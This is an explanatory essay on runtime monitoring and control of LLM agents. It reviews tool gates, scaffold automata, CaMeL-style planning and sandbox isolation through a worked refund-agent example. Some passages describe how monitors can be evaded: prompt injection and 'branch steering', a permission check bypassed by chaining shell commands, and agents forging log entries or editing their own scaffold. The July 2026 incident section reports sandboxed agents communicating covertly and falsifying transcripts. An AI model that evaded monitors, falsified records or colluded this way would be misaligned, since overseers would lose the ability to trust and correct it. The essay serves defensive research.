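Scaffolds often stop a run after a fixed number of steps, N. The definitions are made for endless traces, so we add an event *end* that repeats forever once the run has stopped. The assumption contains all traces in which *end* begins after at most N other events. After N events, the trace can only continue with *end* forever, and that continuation either satisfies the requirement or violates it. Every requirement about recorded events therefore has a verdict by step N. R3 is still undecided because the trace doesn't record leaks.

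The limit also changes what R2 means, because a refund that settles after the last step now counts as a violation. Likewise, in Xiao and colleagues' monitor, a rule that requires a response to some trigger stays open until the response comes, and fails if the session ends first. Alternatively, a monitor could keep reading the payment system's events after the agent has stopped. No new request can then appear, so the monitor can report R2 as satisfied once a *done* has followed the last request. But it can no longer report a violation, because the settlement could still come later.

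A verdict is guaranteed by step N, but for R2 the step limit alone does not let the monitor reach one earlier. Even with one step left, an open refund may still settle, and if none is open, the agent may request one.

To reach a verdict earlier, the monitor needs another fact. Suppose N is 30 and a refund never settles sooner than five events after its request. If the agent requests a refund at step 26 or later and no other refund is open, the monitor can report a violation immediately. The operator could prevent such late requests by withdrawing the refund tool after step 25. OpenAI's interface supports this by letting the application narrow the list of allowed tools at each API request. Once the tool is withdrawn, the monitor can report R2 as satisfied as soon as no refund is open.

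A tight limit on turns can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. GLM-4-9B had succeeded on 17.3% of airline tasks by turn 15 and 28.7% by turn 30. In a separate test on retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B gained little from longer runs. Its success rate rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30, and didn't rise further at 80.

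### AGENT-C: checking each call during generation

A step limit and a list of tools stay the same whatever the agent has done so far. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (December 2025) introduced AGENT-C, which makes the permitted tool calls depend on the agent's earlier actions.

The operator first writes rules in a small specification language. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls in order. *Forall* and *Exists* restrict the arguments of a tool's calls. Rules can also refer to earlier outputs and to the current contents of a database. For the refund agent, a *Before* rule could require a successful identity check before any refund, and require that the order belongs to the customer identified by that check. This would fix a flaw in R1, which lets one customer's authentication cover another customer's refund.

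AGENT-C then translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all or some positions in the trace. The refund rule becomes

∀t (tool_t = refund → ∃t′ < t (tool_t′ = identity check ∧ φ)),

where φ contains the conditions on success and ownership. The translation also states that every run ends at some point and stays ended, the same device as the *end* event above but with no fixed N.

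When the model starts a tool call, AGENT-C lets it write the tool's name and then the arguments, checking each argument's type. Once the call is complete, AGENT-C reads the relevant database entries and appends the call to the trace. The solver Z3 then searches for a way to make the trace and the rules true together. If it finds one, some continuation of the trace still complies, and the call can run. If it doesn't, AGENT-C discards the call. AGENT-C therefore blocks every call that would move the verdict to "violated", as well as any call for which Z3 runs out of time.

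After a rejection, the model has to try again. With an open-weight model, AGENT-C deletes the tokens back to the tool's name and samples new ones. Companies that host closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for those models AGENT-C resends the whole prompt. In retail tasks with the model Qwen3-8B, the first method wasted an average of 18 output tokens per query and the second wasted 257. If the attempts run out, AGENT-C inserts a harmless call that records the reason for the rejection, so that the reason is in the model's prompt at the next step.

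A rule of the form "after opening a file, close it" never blocks a call on its own, because the model may still close the file later. AGENT-C checks such obligations when the model tries to finish. If one is unmet, the run ends with an error, but nothing forces the model to make the missing call. AGENT-C would treat R2 the same way.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tested the system on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 34 adversarial tasks in which the user pursues a forbidden goal. Across all tasks, the share of runs that followed the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Newer models have replaced both, and the companies' documentation examples now use Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

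Utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while following the policy, rose in both domains:

| Model | Retail, without → with AGENT-C | Airline, without → with AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

With each domain weighted by its number of tasks, this is a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The paper's abstract gives higher figures (71.8% to 75.2% and 66.1% to 70.6%), which don't follow from its results by domain.

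A theorem in the paper states that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call AGENT-C allows. This holds for every model, so the 100% compliance result mainly confirms that the implementation works. The utility figures, by contrast, are measurements and could differ for other models or tasks. The finding that no adversarial task led to harm might also not hold for other models or tasks, except where the rules forbid the harmful calls.

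The theorem, too, holds only if the rules express the policy correctly, the functions that read the database return correct values, and no other process changes the data between the check and the call. Rules about consent are a particular weakness. In the experiments, the agent had an extra tool that records the user's approval. AGENT-C can guarantee that the agent called this tool before a transaction, but not that the user had agreed to anything.

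If these conditions hold, the monitor can take the enforced rules as a sound assumption, and R1 is satisfied from the start. The monitor then only has to detect a failure of the gate. This requires a log that doesn't come from the gate, such as the payment service's record of requests. A *req* before any *auth* in that log would contradict the assumption at once.

### Blocking calls and finishing tasks

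Preventing forbidden calls doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task in a permitted way. Sah and colleagues compared agents with and without a verifier in 2,970 runs on τ-bench. The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of the non-compliant calls the agents proposed. But the share of tasks the agents completed correctly and without any violation was below 5% in most settings and never exceeded 5.3%.

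Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call this relationship the most consequential empirical finding in the 38 studies they surveyed for *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, but they note that it rests on a single study and needs independent replication. They attribute it to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes.

Judging by the study's own figures, blocking seems to have contributed little to the low rate. Without a verifier, agents completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely, so there were almost no safe completions for blocking to prevent. The share of tasks completed, safely or not, changed by less than four percentage points with a verifier in every setting. The verifier's clear drawback was extra computation, since agents with one used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

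The verifier was also much weaker than a gate like AGENT-C. It was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the third went through anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs, so it can't explain many of the violations. A bigger problem was that agents invented identifiers, which made up over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail tasks. In one run without a verifier, a user hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and gave the agent access to an existing account. The verifier would have let this lookup pass, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer.

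Studies of deterministic gates report smaller losses in task success, and sometimes gains. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench with and without their gate. The gate reduced the number of executed calls that broke the policy from at least 33 to zero. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals, a difference that could easily be chance. When the gate refused without explanation, success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant loss.

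*NOMOS* (2026) found that a gate raised success on τ²-bench's airline tasks. A forbidden cancellation would corrupt the final database and fail the task anyway, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar gain from small Python checks on arguments and database entries. But in AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, legitimate work can look exactly like an attack, and the gate in *NOMOS* cut completion of harmless tasks by up to 76 percentage points. A gate blocks more legitimate work when the database doesn't show which calls are wrong and only the intention behind them does.

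### One permitted action with many effects

All of this assumes that an action's name describes what the action does, which may not be true of general tools. For example, the code_exec tool in OpenAI's guide runs any Python code the model writes. Suppose the refund agent has code_exec but no refund tool. A script could then contact the payment service directly, and the trace would record only *other*. If *req* covers any refund request, the assumption that it never occurs is now unsound, and the monitor has already reported R2 as satisfied. If *req* covers only the refund tool, the verdict is correct but no longer covers the refunds the operator cares about.

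The monitor probably wouldn't detect this. The event *other* fits the assumption, and so does a *done* with no request before it, unless the assumption also requires every settlement to follow a request. The sandbox's network limits determine whether the script can reach the payment service.

Sankar and colleagues' gate can't determine what a shell command will do, so it stops every shell command. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks used tools of this kind. The experimenters also tested agents that could read data but not change anything. This restriction reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Only the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, were unaffected. Removing actions is therefore an effective safeguard, but it reduces an agent's usefulness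 more when more ordinary tasks need those actions.

Free-text arguments cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A grammar can guarantee that a message is a string, but not that the string contains no customer data. In the customer-service and travel parts of DTap, attacks that do harm through the wording of a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the gate and 41.0% without it.

R3 therefore gains little from a list of tools. Removing *send* isn't enough if the agent can still type a customer's address into a web search. To justify assuming that no data leaves, the operator has to close every tool argument that can carry the model's own text outside. For instance, a send_confirmation tool could take no arguments and have ordinary code fill in a fixed template and look up the recipient in the customer's record.

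OpenAI recommends this design for a different reason, to spare the model work. If the application already has the order number, the guide suggests giving the model a submit_refund tool with no arguments and having the code supply the number. The design also helps with R1, because the refund can go only to the order that the application has selected, and the model can't supply an invented identifier. It doesn't help with R2, since the refund may still never settle. For R3, it has a serious drawback, because an agent that sends only templates can't answer a customer's question in its own words.

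## What can be assumed from the program that calls the model?

A list of tools limits which events can occur but not their order. The order depends on the model's outputs and on what the scaffold does with each one. Since the scaffold is an ordinary program, an engineer can keep its branches, loops and stored flags exactly as they are in the code and allow the model to return any output at each call. The engineer then assumes only that the run follows some path through this code.

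### Every model call as a free choice

Let a state s of the scaffold be the line it has reached, together with the flags that later branches depend on. When the scaffold calls the model in state s, the model returns a string y, and the code that parses y takes the scaffold to a next state δ(s, y). The engineer, or an extraction tool, draws a transition from s to every state in

{δ(s, y) : y is any string}

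and labels it with the event that the scaffold logs on the way. There are infinitely many strings but few next states, because the parser sorts the strings into a handful of cases, such as a well-formed call to an available tool, a final answer or an error. Tool results, timeouts and exceptions get the same treatment. This gives a finite automaton, and the assumption A is the set of all infinite event sequences along its paths.

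A is sound whatever the model does. The strings that the model can produce in state s are a subset of all strings, so the automaton has a transition for every step the real system can take. By induction on the number of steps, every run follows a path in the automaton, and so T ⊆ A. The argument does not depend on the model's training, prompt or probabilities, so it still holds when an attacker plants instructions in an email or the operator switches to a newer model.

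The automaton extracted from the program must include every transition that the code permits. Otherwise, the assumption A may exclude a real run. An extra transition can only prevent the monitor from reaching some verdicts.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for agents that write programs. In its system, ELBA, the model returns a program in Haskell, a language whose type checker can limit a program's effects, and the scaffold runs only programs that pass the type check. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary computable function from prompts to programs. It replaces each model call with ordinary code that evaluates this function, checks the result and runs it. This turns the agent into a normal Haskell program, so anything the type system guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for the agent.

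Turning the scaffold into a finite automaton discards most of its data but makes the monitor's task computable. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, distinguish sound monitors, which give a definite verdict only if it is inevitable, from perfect ones, which give it whenever it is inevitable. For some systems, no perfect monitor can exist. For example, whether a deterministic program will halt is settled before it starts, but no monitor can work out the answer for every program. For LTL requirements on finite-state systems, a perfect monitor can always be computed.

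### A lock and a timeout in the refund agent

Suppose the refund tool puts each request in a queue. A payout routine in the scaffold later sends the refund to the payment service and logs *done* when the service confirms it. If a second request arrives for the same ticket (one customer's case) while a refund is pending, the code deletes the queued refund and locks the ticket permanently, and a member of staff has to take over. For the trace of one ticket, the automaton has three states:

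| Scaffold state | *req* | *done* | *auth*, *send*, *other* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund pending | → refund pending | cannot occur | no change |
| Refund pending | → locked | → no refund pending | no change |
| Locked | cannot occur | cannot occur | no change |

As under A_jam, two requests without a *done* between them refute R2, so R2 is monitorable and the same monitor works. But A_jam was a belief about somebody else's payment service, whereas the operator can read the few lines of code that make up the lock.

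By contrast, a gate that only refuses the second request leaves R2 undecidable. The model can repeat any free choice forever, so an automaton of this kind can decide R2 only where the code permanently rules something out. The drawback of ruling something out permanently is that an accidental duplicate request now makes the customer lose an automatic refund.

The engineer has to read those few lines carefully. If the payout routine has already sent the refund when the second request arrives, *done* may appear after the lock, in which case the "violated" verdict was wrong. Making the refund tool wait for any payout in progress prevents this. If the programmer forgets to add the wait, the monitor still detects a late *done*, because the automaton doesn't allow *done* in the locked state, and changes the verdict to out-of-model.

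The lock doesn't help with a single request that never settles, so the scaffold also needs a timeout. Suppose that if no *done* has come within D events of a request, the code deletes the queued refund, logs a new event *fail* and closes the ticket for good. Every request now leads to *done*, *fail* or a lock within D events, so R2 is a safety property, as it was under A_D. The ticket has to stay closed because otherwise a later refund on it could settle, and its *done* would also answer the failed request.

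Alternatively, the timeout could force a settlement by crediting the customer's account in the operator's own database and logging *done*. If the code does this in place of both the lock and the *fail* event, every path satisfies R2 and the monitor reports "satisfied" before the first event. But that verdict depends on the database write succeeding and the scaffold still running when the timeout is due. A cautious engineer would add a crash transition to every state, and the monitor could then no longer report "satisfied" that early.

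If the refund tool verifies that the customer has passed the identity check, a static check of the automaton proves R1 before deployment. A monitor for R1 then mainly tests whether the automaton was extracted correctly.

Static analysis can also run alongside the monitor. Stucki and colleagues check whether a program collects only the data it needs, which requires comparing several runs. For example, a program might receive x and y but always return x. Observing more runs can never prove that y is useless, because y might still affect the output for some untried value of x. Their monitor therefore takes two values of y from recorded runs and uses a solver to analyse the program's code and check whether any x would make the outputs differ. If none would, the monitor reports a violation. If the analysis is too imprecise to tell, the monitor gives no verdict.

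### Agentproof: extracting the automaton automatically

Drawing such automata by hand takes time, and developers change their scaffolds often. Several popular frameworks already represent an agent's workflow as a graph of model calls, tools, routing decisions and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, March 2026) presents a tool that reads this graph from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit.

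The tool first runs six structural checks, which test whether the run can reach every exit, whether every reachable node leads to an exit, whether any node is a dead end, whether every edge out of a router is conditional, whether the graph contains a human approval step, and whether every tool node declares its tools. A stricter approval check deletes all human nodes and searches for a path to a sensitive tool, since any such path bypasses approval.

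Developers can also write temporal policies in a small language with seven forms, such as "never *a*" and "*b* within k steps of *a*". Agentproof compiles each policy into an automaton and searches its product with the workflow graph, in which each state pairs a graph node with an automaton state. The search starts from the initial pair, follows every edge and advances the automaton at each node. There are at most |V| · |Q| pairs for a graph with |V| nodes and an automaton with |Q| states. If no reachable pair violates the policy, no path through the graph does. The search treats every routing decision as possible, so it is sound but may produce false alarms. The same automata can monitor the agent at runtime.

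The policy written "*a* -> F *b*" is weaker than R2, though it looks similar. Its automaton reports a violation only when *a* occurs again before *b*, so it accepts a single refund request that never settles, and a workflow that drafts one email and skips the required review. For the refund agent with its lock, this three-state automaton is the right monitor for R2, because a second request before *done* rules out settlement. Without the lock, the automaton would raise false alarms, since one later *done* could still satisfy R2.

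Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects. In one of these, an email agent had a branch that drafted replies but no edge from it to the step that sends them. Ten workflows had no human approval step, though some of those arguably needed none because they carried little risk. The researchers wrote the workflows and planted defects in them, so these counts show that the tool finds such defects but not how common they are in practice. The static search also found a policy violation that ten random simulated runs of the workflow had missed.

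The method is fast enough to be practical. The structural checks took 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph of 5,000 nodes, and five compiled monitors processed 1,000 events in 4 milliseconds. The policy searches explored at most 24 pairs of states on the 18 workflows, so their speed on large graphs is inferred from the bound, not measured.

It is harder to establish that the extracted graph matches the running program. On 27 small test cases, Agentproof found every node and edge. But it recognises human approval steps in LangGraph by the word "human" in their names, so it misses one called "manager_review" and raises a false alarm. Accepting a model call named "humanize_reply" as an approval would be more dangerous, because the tool would then certify a path that no person checks. The graph may also hide events. If a node is itself an agent that calls tools in a loop, the graph shows one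 step where the trace contains many.

Extraction also has to start from the code that runs, including its bugs. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault from March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its permission check compared only the first part of a chained shell command with the list of forbidden commands, so a forbidden command could get through if it followed a harmless one. An automaton based on the documentation would have excluded runs that the program allowed.

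Loops need separate attention because a step limit guarantees a verdict on R2 in runs that would otherwise be open-ended. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) introduces a static analysis that looks for feedback loops in agent code that can repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective bound. Earlier analysers of agent code, including Agentproof, did not check specifically for such loops.

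### Lean4Agent: assuming that the model does its job

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from June 2026, also verifies workflow graphs, but it relies on an assumption about the learned part itself. It describes workflows in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each model step has a precondition and a postcondition, which a language model writes based on the step's instructions. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything that later steps require. The proofs use a premise called LLMExec. For every step i and every context Π,

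if Π satisfies pre_i, then there is an output context Π′ = LLM(v_i, Π) that satisfies post_i,

where v_i is the step's node in the workflow. Suppose one step tells the model to answer a customer without revealing personal data, and its postcondition is that the message contains none. With LLMExec, Lean could prove that the workflow complies with R3, even though an instruction planted in the customer's email might make the model reveal an address.

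The premise as printed is also too weak for a monitor, because it requires only that a suitable output exists. To rule out leaks from A, the operator would have to know that every output the model can produce satisfies the postcondition.

Wang and colleagues present the proofs as evidence that a workflow's specification is self-contained, and after a run they check whether each step met its postcondition. Lean or a Python program checks the precise conditions, and another language model evaluates those stated only in words. In tests with five models on 50 hard programming tasks and 100 questions about AI papers, workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by 11.94% on average, so consistent instructions seem to help agents. The result doesn't limit how often a step misses its postcondition, so a monitor can't use LLMExec as a sound assumption.

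### CaMeL: a new program for each task

A fixed workflow suits tasks that its developer foresaw. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has a language model write a separate program for each request. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It has not yet seen any emails, web pages or other untrusted data.
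2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a date.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python uses these records to allow or deny the call.

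The refund agent's plan might fetch the order, have the quarantined model classify the complaint, request a refund if the goods arrived damaged, and send a confirmation. Every path through this plan contains at most one *req*. If the operator runs only this plan for the task, the monitor can report R2 as satisfied once the refund has settled. A planted instruction to "refund the order twice" might change the quarantined model's classification, but it can't add a second *req*.

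The assumption comes from the finished program, so it doesn't depend on the reliability of the language model that wrote the plan. If the privileged model writes a plan that requests a refund before checking the customer's identity, the paths of the plan include that mistake. This matters in customer service, where the user whom CaMeL trusts is the customer, who may well ask the agent to skip the identity check.

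Nikolaou and colleagues' tool, CaMeLoT, checks for such mistakes before the plan runs. It turns the plan into a finite automaton with a free choice at every branch and loop, and a model checker tests the automaton against temporal rules. If a rule fails, the privileged model gets a description of the offending path and revises the plan. One rule for a security team, which has the same form as R2, is that the agent must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it creates. The researchers wrote seven unsafe versions of a plan by hand, each breaking a different rule, and CaMeLoT rejected all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL stopped only one, as they expected, because CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time.

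A static check of the plan can establish that the agent will call the tool for resolving tickets, but not that the call will succeed. For R2, it could confirm that every refund request leads to a step that waits for settlement, but not whether the payment will arrive. Loops can also cause false alarms. If the automaton always allows another iteration, it contains a path that never leaves the loop, and any obligation due after the loop fails on that path, even though a real loop over a list of twenty emails would end. To avoid this, the engineer has to add the condition that loops finish, and needs a reason to believe it.

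### CaMeL's results and costs

In its original evaluation on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks, according to Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). The benchmark counted two attacks as successful, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains both. In one, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, which included making a payment. CaMeL's designers had excluded this case. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text search counted the quotation as a successful attack.

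Later papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. Reruns in 2026 found much lower completion rates. For example, *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the published code and ran it on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

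In Zhou and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's 21 tasks in the messaging program Slack, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with its data policies on and 13 to 17 with them off, depending on the model. This suggests that most of the loss on these tasks comes from the policies. Writing the plan in advance seems to cause much less of it, and the monitor needs only that plan to bound the sequence of calls. R3 concerns what the messages contain, so for R3 the operator would need the policies despite the loss.

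The attacks in this benchmark are no longer a good test of a defence, because all four models that Zhou and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted every attack even without policies. The researchers then simulated a fully compromised model by replacing a sub-agent's task with the attacker's text whenever the sub-agent read that text. Between 16% and 42% of these attacks on their own system succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none of the 735 attacks per model succeeded with policies. A defence that treats the model as free to choose any output has to pass this kind of test, and ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether it can.

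CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task, with the older model GPT-4o. Tallam and Miller add that every tool needs a policy that must be maintained, and this work grows with the number of interfaces, of which a large company may have hundreds.

### Plans and scaffolds that change during a run

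Many agents can't plan everything in advance, because what they read determines what they should do next. ELBA allows for this by letting a program that the model writes fetch data and call the model again. The new program has to pass the same type check or a stricter one. Zhou and colleagues' theorem covers these nested calls up to a fixed depth.

A verdict based on the agent's first plan can be wrong if the agent later replans. Suppose the first plan contains one refund request, the refund settles, and the monitor reports R2 as satisfied. If the agent then writes a second plan with another request that never settles, the verdict was wrong. A sound automaton must therefore allow any permitted action at every point where the agent may replan. Types can narrow this set of actions. If the first plan gives its successor a type that excludes refunds, no later program can request one, and the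 early verdict on R2 is correct.

The scaffold may also change. Xavier and colleagues point out that some frameworks let a running workflow add agents or alter its transitions. The earlier checks then no longer apply, so they suggest verifying the graph again after each change or forbidding changes. A coding agent with write access to its own scaffold could also edit the code from which the engineer extracted the automaton.

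The monitor would detect some of these edits. For example, if the agent removed the lock from the refund tool, a *done* after two requests would contradict the automaton. But if it removed the line that logs refund requests, the trace would look harmless and the monitor would keep issuing verdicts based on an assumption that no longer holds. Only write protection for the scaffold's files and an independent log can prevent this, and both have to come from outside the scaffold.

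### Graphs that exclude almost nothing

Even a faithful automaton may be of little use. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a case from its reruns of CaMeL without policies, in which the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had to write the plan without access to the file's contents, so it wrote a loop with a branch for every tool and let the contents select the branch. An attack through the file then succeeded in two trials. The plan limited the run to its own paths, but those paths included every sequence of tool calls.

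Agents that operate a computer through its screen come close to this by necessity. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote complete plans for such tasks before it saw the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run didn't use. The approach retained at most 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents.

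More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. Foerster and colleagues describe an attack they call branch steering, in which an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. The automaton allows every step of this run, so the monitor has nothing to report unless a requirement mentions that website and the trace records the visit. The trace may not record it, because the events are mostly clicks at screen coordinates.

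The ordinary agent loop is the simplest permissive graph, and its automaton excludes only what the list of tools already excludes. An operator can still add a lock or a timeout to such an agent, because these go in the refund tool's code and work with any loop.

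## What can be assumed from the sandbox the agent runs in?

A lock in the refund tool limits refunds only if the agent has to use that tool. An agent that can run its own code might contact the payment service directly, edit the tool or delete lines from the log. The sandbox has to prevent this, and it can give a monitor three separate assumptions:

- *Confinement*: the agent can affect the outside world only through known exits, such as a network proxy or a shared folder.
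- *Completeness*: the monitor receives an event for everything that passes through an exit.
- *Integrity*: the agent cannot alter the monitor or the record that the monitor reads.

### How the assumptions enter the verdicts

R3, which forbids leaks, needs all of them. Suppose the monitor receives an event *exit* whenever anything leaves the sandbox. It still can't observe leaks, but confinement and completeness together justify the assumption

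A_exit = G(leak → exit).

As with the mail gateway described earlier, no leak has happened as long as the trace contains no *exit*. If the operator then permanently closes the exits, no leak can happen later either, and the monitor can report R3 as satisfied. That verdict is wrong if data left by an unknown route, if a known exit failed to log it, or if the agent deleted the log entry. The monitor can't detect these errors because the trace is the same as it would be without a leak.

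If every way out of the sandbox were closed from the start, the sandbox alone would be enough to keep data inside. But many agents call a model on another company's servers, so the prompt leaves the sandbox at every step. For these agents, the monitor can only check a substitute requirement, for example that the agent connects only to listed addresses.

Even for R1 and R2, which concern events that the trace contains, the monitor reads a record of those events that can be wrong. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* defines four basic faults: the record can lose an event, repeat one, swap two neighbours or replace one event with another. The table shows how a single fault can affect R1, which forbids refund requests before authentication, and R2, which requires every refund to settle. For R2, the scaffold has the lock described earlier, so a second request before any *done*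 counts as a violation.

| Fault | R1: what happened → what the record contains | R2 with the lock: what happened → what the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lost event | *req, auth* → *auth*: wrongly satisfied | *req, done, req* → *req, req*: wrongly violated |
| Repeated event | no effect on the verdict | *req* → *req, req*: wrongly violated |
| Swapped events | *auth, req* → *req, auth*: wrongly violated | *req, done, req* → *req, req, done*: wrongly violated |
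| Replaced event | *other, req* → *auth, req*: wrongly satisfied | *req, done, req* → *req, other, req*: wrongly violated |

Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite a given kind of fault. They prove that a verdict that is trustworthy under one such fault is trustworthy under any number of them, so an engineer only has to check single faults. Neither verdict on R1 is trustworthy if an event is lost, but both are if an event is repeated, because repetition never changes whether *auth* or *req* came first.

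Lost events do less harm to verdicts based on a recorded event than to verdicts based on the absence of one. If the record can miss events but never contains invented ones, a recorded connection to a forbidden address still proves a violation. A record without such a connection does not prove "no leak so far", because the connection may have happened and gone unrecorded.

Records also lose events for ordinary reasons, such as network problems, partial instrumentation, sampling and logging failures (Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, 2017). If the monitor knows where the gap is, it can avoid wrong verdicts. *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions* (Taleb, Khoury and Hallé) replaces each uncertain event with the set of events it could have been, and converts an ordinary monitor into one that tracks all the possibilities. For R1, a gap after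 the recorded *auth* doesn't affect the verdict. If the gap is at the start of the trace, either *auth* or *req* could have come first, so the monitor can never reach a verdict.

An agent with write access to the record is worse than a faulty network, because it can choose which events to remove or add. If its plan contains one refund request, forging a single *done* is enough to make the monitor report R2 as satisfied.

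### What each isolation boundary relies on

Every program depends on a kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and network connections. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel the agent's programs use and what separates that kernel from the rest of the machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes into those that share the host's kernel, those that rely on a language's runtime and those that give the agent its own kernel. A further step is to give the agent its own kernel in a machine that the processor itself protects.

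| Boundary | How it separates the agent | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel hides other files, processes and networks | The host's kernel |
| Language runtime, such as WebAssembly | The runtime executes the code and offers it only selected functions | The runtime and those functions |
| MicroVM, a small virtual machine | The agent has its own kernel on simulated hardware | The software that simulates the hardware, and the host |
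| Confidential virtual machine | The processor also shields the machine's memory from the host | The processor, its firmware and whatever code controls the exits |

Containers start quickly and run ordinary programs, but they share the host's kernel, and a successful attack on that kernel can expose the whole host. gVisor, a tool from Google, intercepts many of the agent's requests before they reach the kernel. According to The Stack, an attacker might then have to break gVisor and then the host's kernel. MicroVMs avoid the shared kernel, and OpenAI used them for its agents. Prasakis treats containers as weaker than microVMs but does not rank every shared-kernel method below microVMs, since the comparison depends on the attacker and the quality of the implementation.

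Stronger separation takes time to set up. *Sandlock* (2026) describes agent workloads in which a single run of Python code lasts 50 milliseconds, so a container or microVM can be disproportionate. Sandlock instead uses the confinement features of the host's Linux kernel and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. This gains speed, but the designer has to rely on that kernel again.

A virtual machine is also a large piece of software, and even a simulated display adds code that an agent can attack. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. This conclusion comes from a test with the model GPT-5.6-Cyber.

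### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large evaluation, assuming that sandboxes kept its agents isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated anyway and that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

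The falsified parts were all small. The tasks were about hacking, and one of the models was unusually persistent, so these figures aren't estimates of how often a refund agent would do the same. But if supposedly isolated agents communicate in even one run, the assumption that they are isolated is unsound.

The incident also shows why an engineer shouldn't treat the assumptions as independent. If confinement and integrity each failed independently in 1% of runs, both would fail in one run in 10,000. When one agent has a reason to defeat both, they can fail together much more often. And if agents communicate, a monitor that watches each one separately may miss a leak in which one agent passes the data to another, which sends it out.

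A monitor's verdicts apply only to the workloads it watches. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and training runs of its most capable models, and did not cover every workload that used tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

### Airlock: policy and records outside the agent's machine

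In many designs, the program that enforces the policy runs on the same machine as the agent, or depends on the same host. An agent that takes over that machine can change both the policy and the log. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) separates the agent from both by using two confidential virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host. One contains the agent, its tools and its scaffold. The other, the Airlock machine, contains the policy, the real credentials and the program that keeps the log.

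The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use on its own. It has one channel for network connections and one for files, and both lead to the Airlock machine. When the agent requests a new encrypted web connection, the following happens:

1. The Airlock machine checks the destination and the type of request against the operator's policy.
2. It records the connection and sends the record to an outside ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.
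3. Once the ledger has confirmed the entry, the Airlock machine opens the connection itself.
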